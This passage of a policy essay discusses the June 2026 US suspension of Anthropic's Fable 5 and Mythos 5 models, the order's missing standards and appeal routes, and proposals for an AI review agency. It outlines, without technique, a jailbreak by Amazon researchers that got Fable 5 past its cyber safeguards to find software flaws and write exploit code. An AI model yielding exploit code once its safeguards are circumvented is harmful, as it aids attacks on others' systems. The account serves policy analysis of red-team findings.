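In June 2026, the US government took two models off the market without any of these institutions. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

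Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops rival models, then found a jailbreak, a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Rasser writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about 24 hours.

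On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

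Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale, and the government has not published a technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's account. Rasser says it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims.

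On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

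By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Lutnick said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

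OpenAI was also affected. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. De Mooy says that restricted release lasted two weeks.

### What the order lacked

No published standard stated how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would suspend a model. Anthropic admits that the industry had no agreed scale either, and it has since proposed one with other companies. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that only reproduced what weaker models could do would score low on the first point. A regulator would need its own staff to do the scoring, since the developer would prefer a low score.

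The government also did not say who had to prove what. It acted on a claim it did not publish, and Anthropic then had to satisfy officials without knowing what evidence would be enough. In practice, the burden of proof moved to the developer after the model was in use.

In what it has published about the order, the government does not weigh what users would lose. Anthropic says it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, though most of them could switch to an older model. If Fable 5 was worth, hypothetically, $10 billion a year more to the public than the best substitute, 19 days without it cost about $520 million. The shutdown would then be worthwhile if it removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, but not a 1 in 10,000 chance. Officials would also have had to count the two weeks in which defenders of critical infrastructure could not use Mythos 5 to find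 flaws in their systems.

The order also gave Anthropic no clear way to appeal. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. According to Rasser, the government relied on a 2018 export control law, and courts have not settled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, since the software never leaves the country.

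Under the original FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing an order, and would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary would also have to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order, and give written reasons for a final order. A court could overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. None of these steps would require anyone to consider the benefits lost because of the order.

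But the hearing would not have been quick enough to help Anthropic. The secretary would have 30 days to decide after receiving an application, so if Anthropic had applied on 13 June, the decision would have been due by 13 July, almost two weeks after the government lifted its order. Until the secretary made the order final, the courts could have intervened only on constitutional claims.

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical base. Fixed terms for its leaders and a protected budget would make the agency harder for politicians to control. It would review models for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check its findings. For an urgent threat, it could carry out a 72-hour review and issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof throughout, and orders would lapse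 if it missed a deadline.

The most useful part of Rasser's plan for a case like Fable 5 is its range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, so the model could stay available while the two sides argued about how serious the problem was.

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and thinks it can publish the rules while keeping its test methods secret. Export controls on encryption have worked this way, with public limits on key length. She wants the government to publish the thresholds that decide which models it reviews, and to set a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, explain the decision in writing and allow an appeal. They would also publish yearly figures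 on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

Most of these rules would work under any of the four positions, including proof of benefit. The exception is releasing a model by default when officials miss their deadline, because that puts the burden of proof on the government. A law that put the burden on the developer would need another way to make officials decide on time, such as letting the developer ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

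### Capture and established companies

Critics of licensing expect any AI regulator to end up serving either the largest companies or the politicians in power. Rasser replies that both dangers appeared in June without a regulator. One company's unverified report led the government to shut down another company's product. Pentagon officials had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March because of a dispute with the company. Nobody has shown that the June order was retaliation, but the government cannot easily rule it out without published reasons.

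The reply is persuasive about political favouritism. An official who must apply a published threshold and defend the decision before a judge has less room to punish an enemy than one who can send an unexplained letter. The same rules would also make it easier to notice when officials are lenient with a favoured company.

It is less convincing about established companies. Informal dealing does favour them, since a start-up can't expect direct access to a cabinet secretary and can't lend the government engineers and computing power. De Mooy adds that smaller firms and researchers can't negotiate for a place on the unpublished list of organisations with early access. But a formal system can favour large companies too. Under Hassabis's plan, a new company would be exempt until it built a frontier model, and would then face tests that its main rivals had helped to design. The quick support from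 rival chief executives may mean the plan suits companies already at the frontier, although they also had good reason to want protection from another sudden shutdown.

A captured agency could also do more lasting damage than a single bad order. The June order affected two models for less than three weeks, while a licensing agency would rule on every frontier model for years. Random assignment of assessors and funding from a general levy would reduce that risk, but the FRONTIER Act requires neither.

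A new institution would do little about informal pressure if the government also kept its old powers. TechCentral points out that the body Hassabis proposes would leave export controls in place, and quotes the R Street Institute's warning that they had become "a standing policy tool" against any inconvenient company. The original FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting the government restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own emergency procedure. Officials might still avoid that procedure by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign users.
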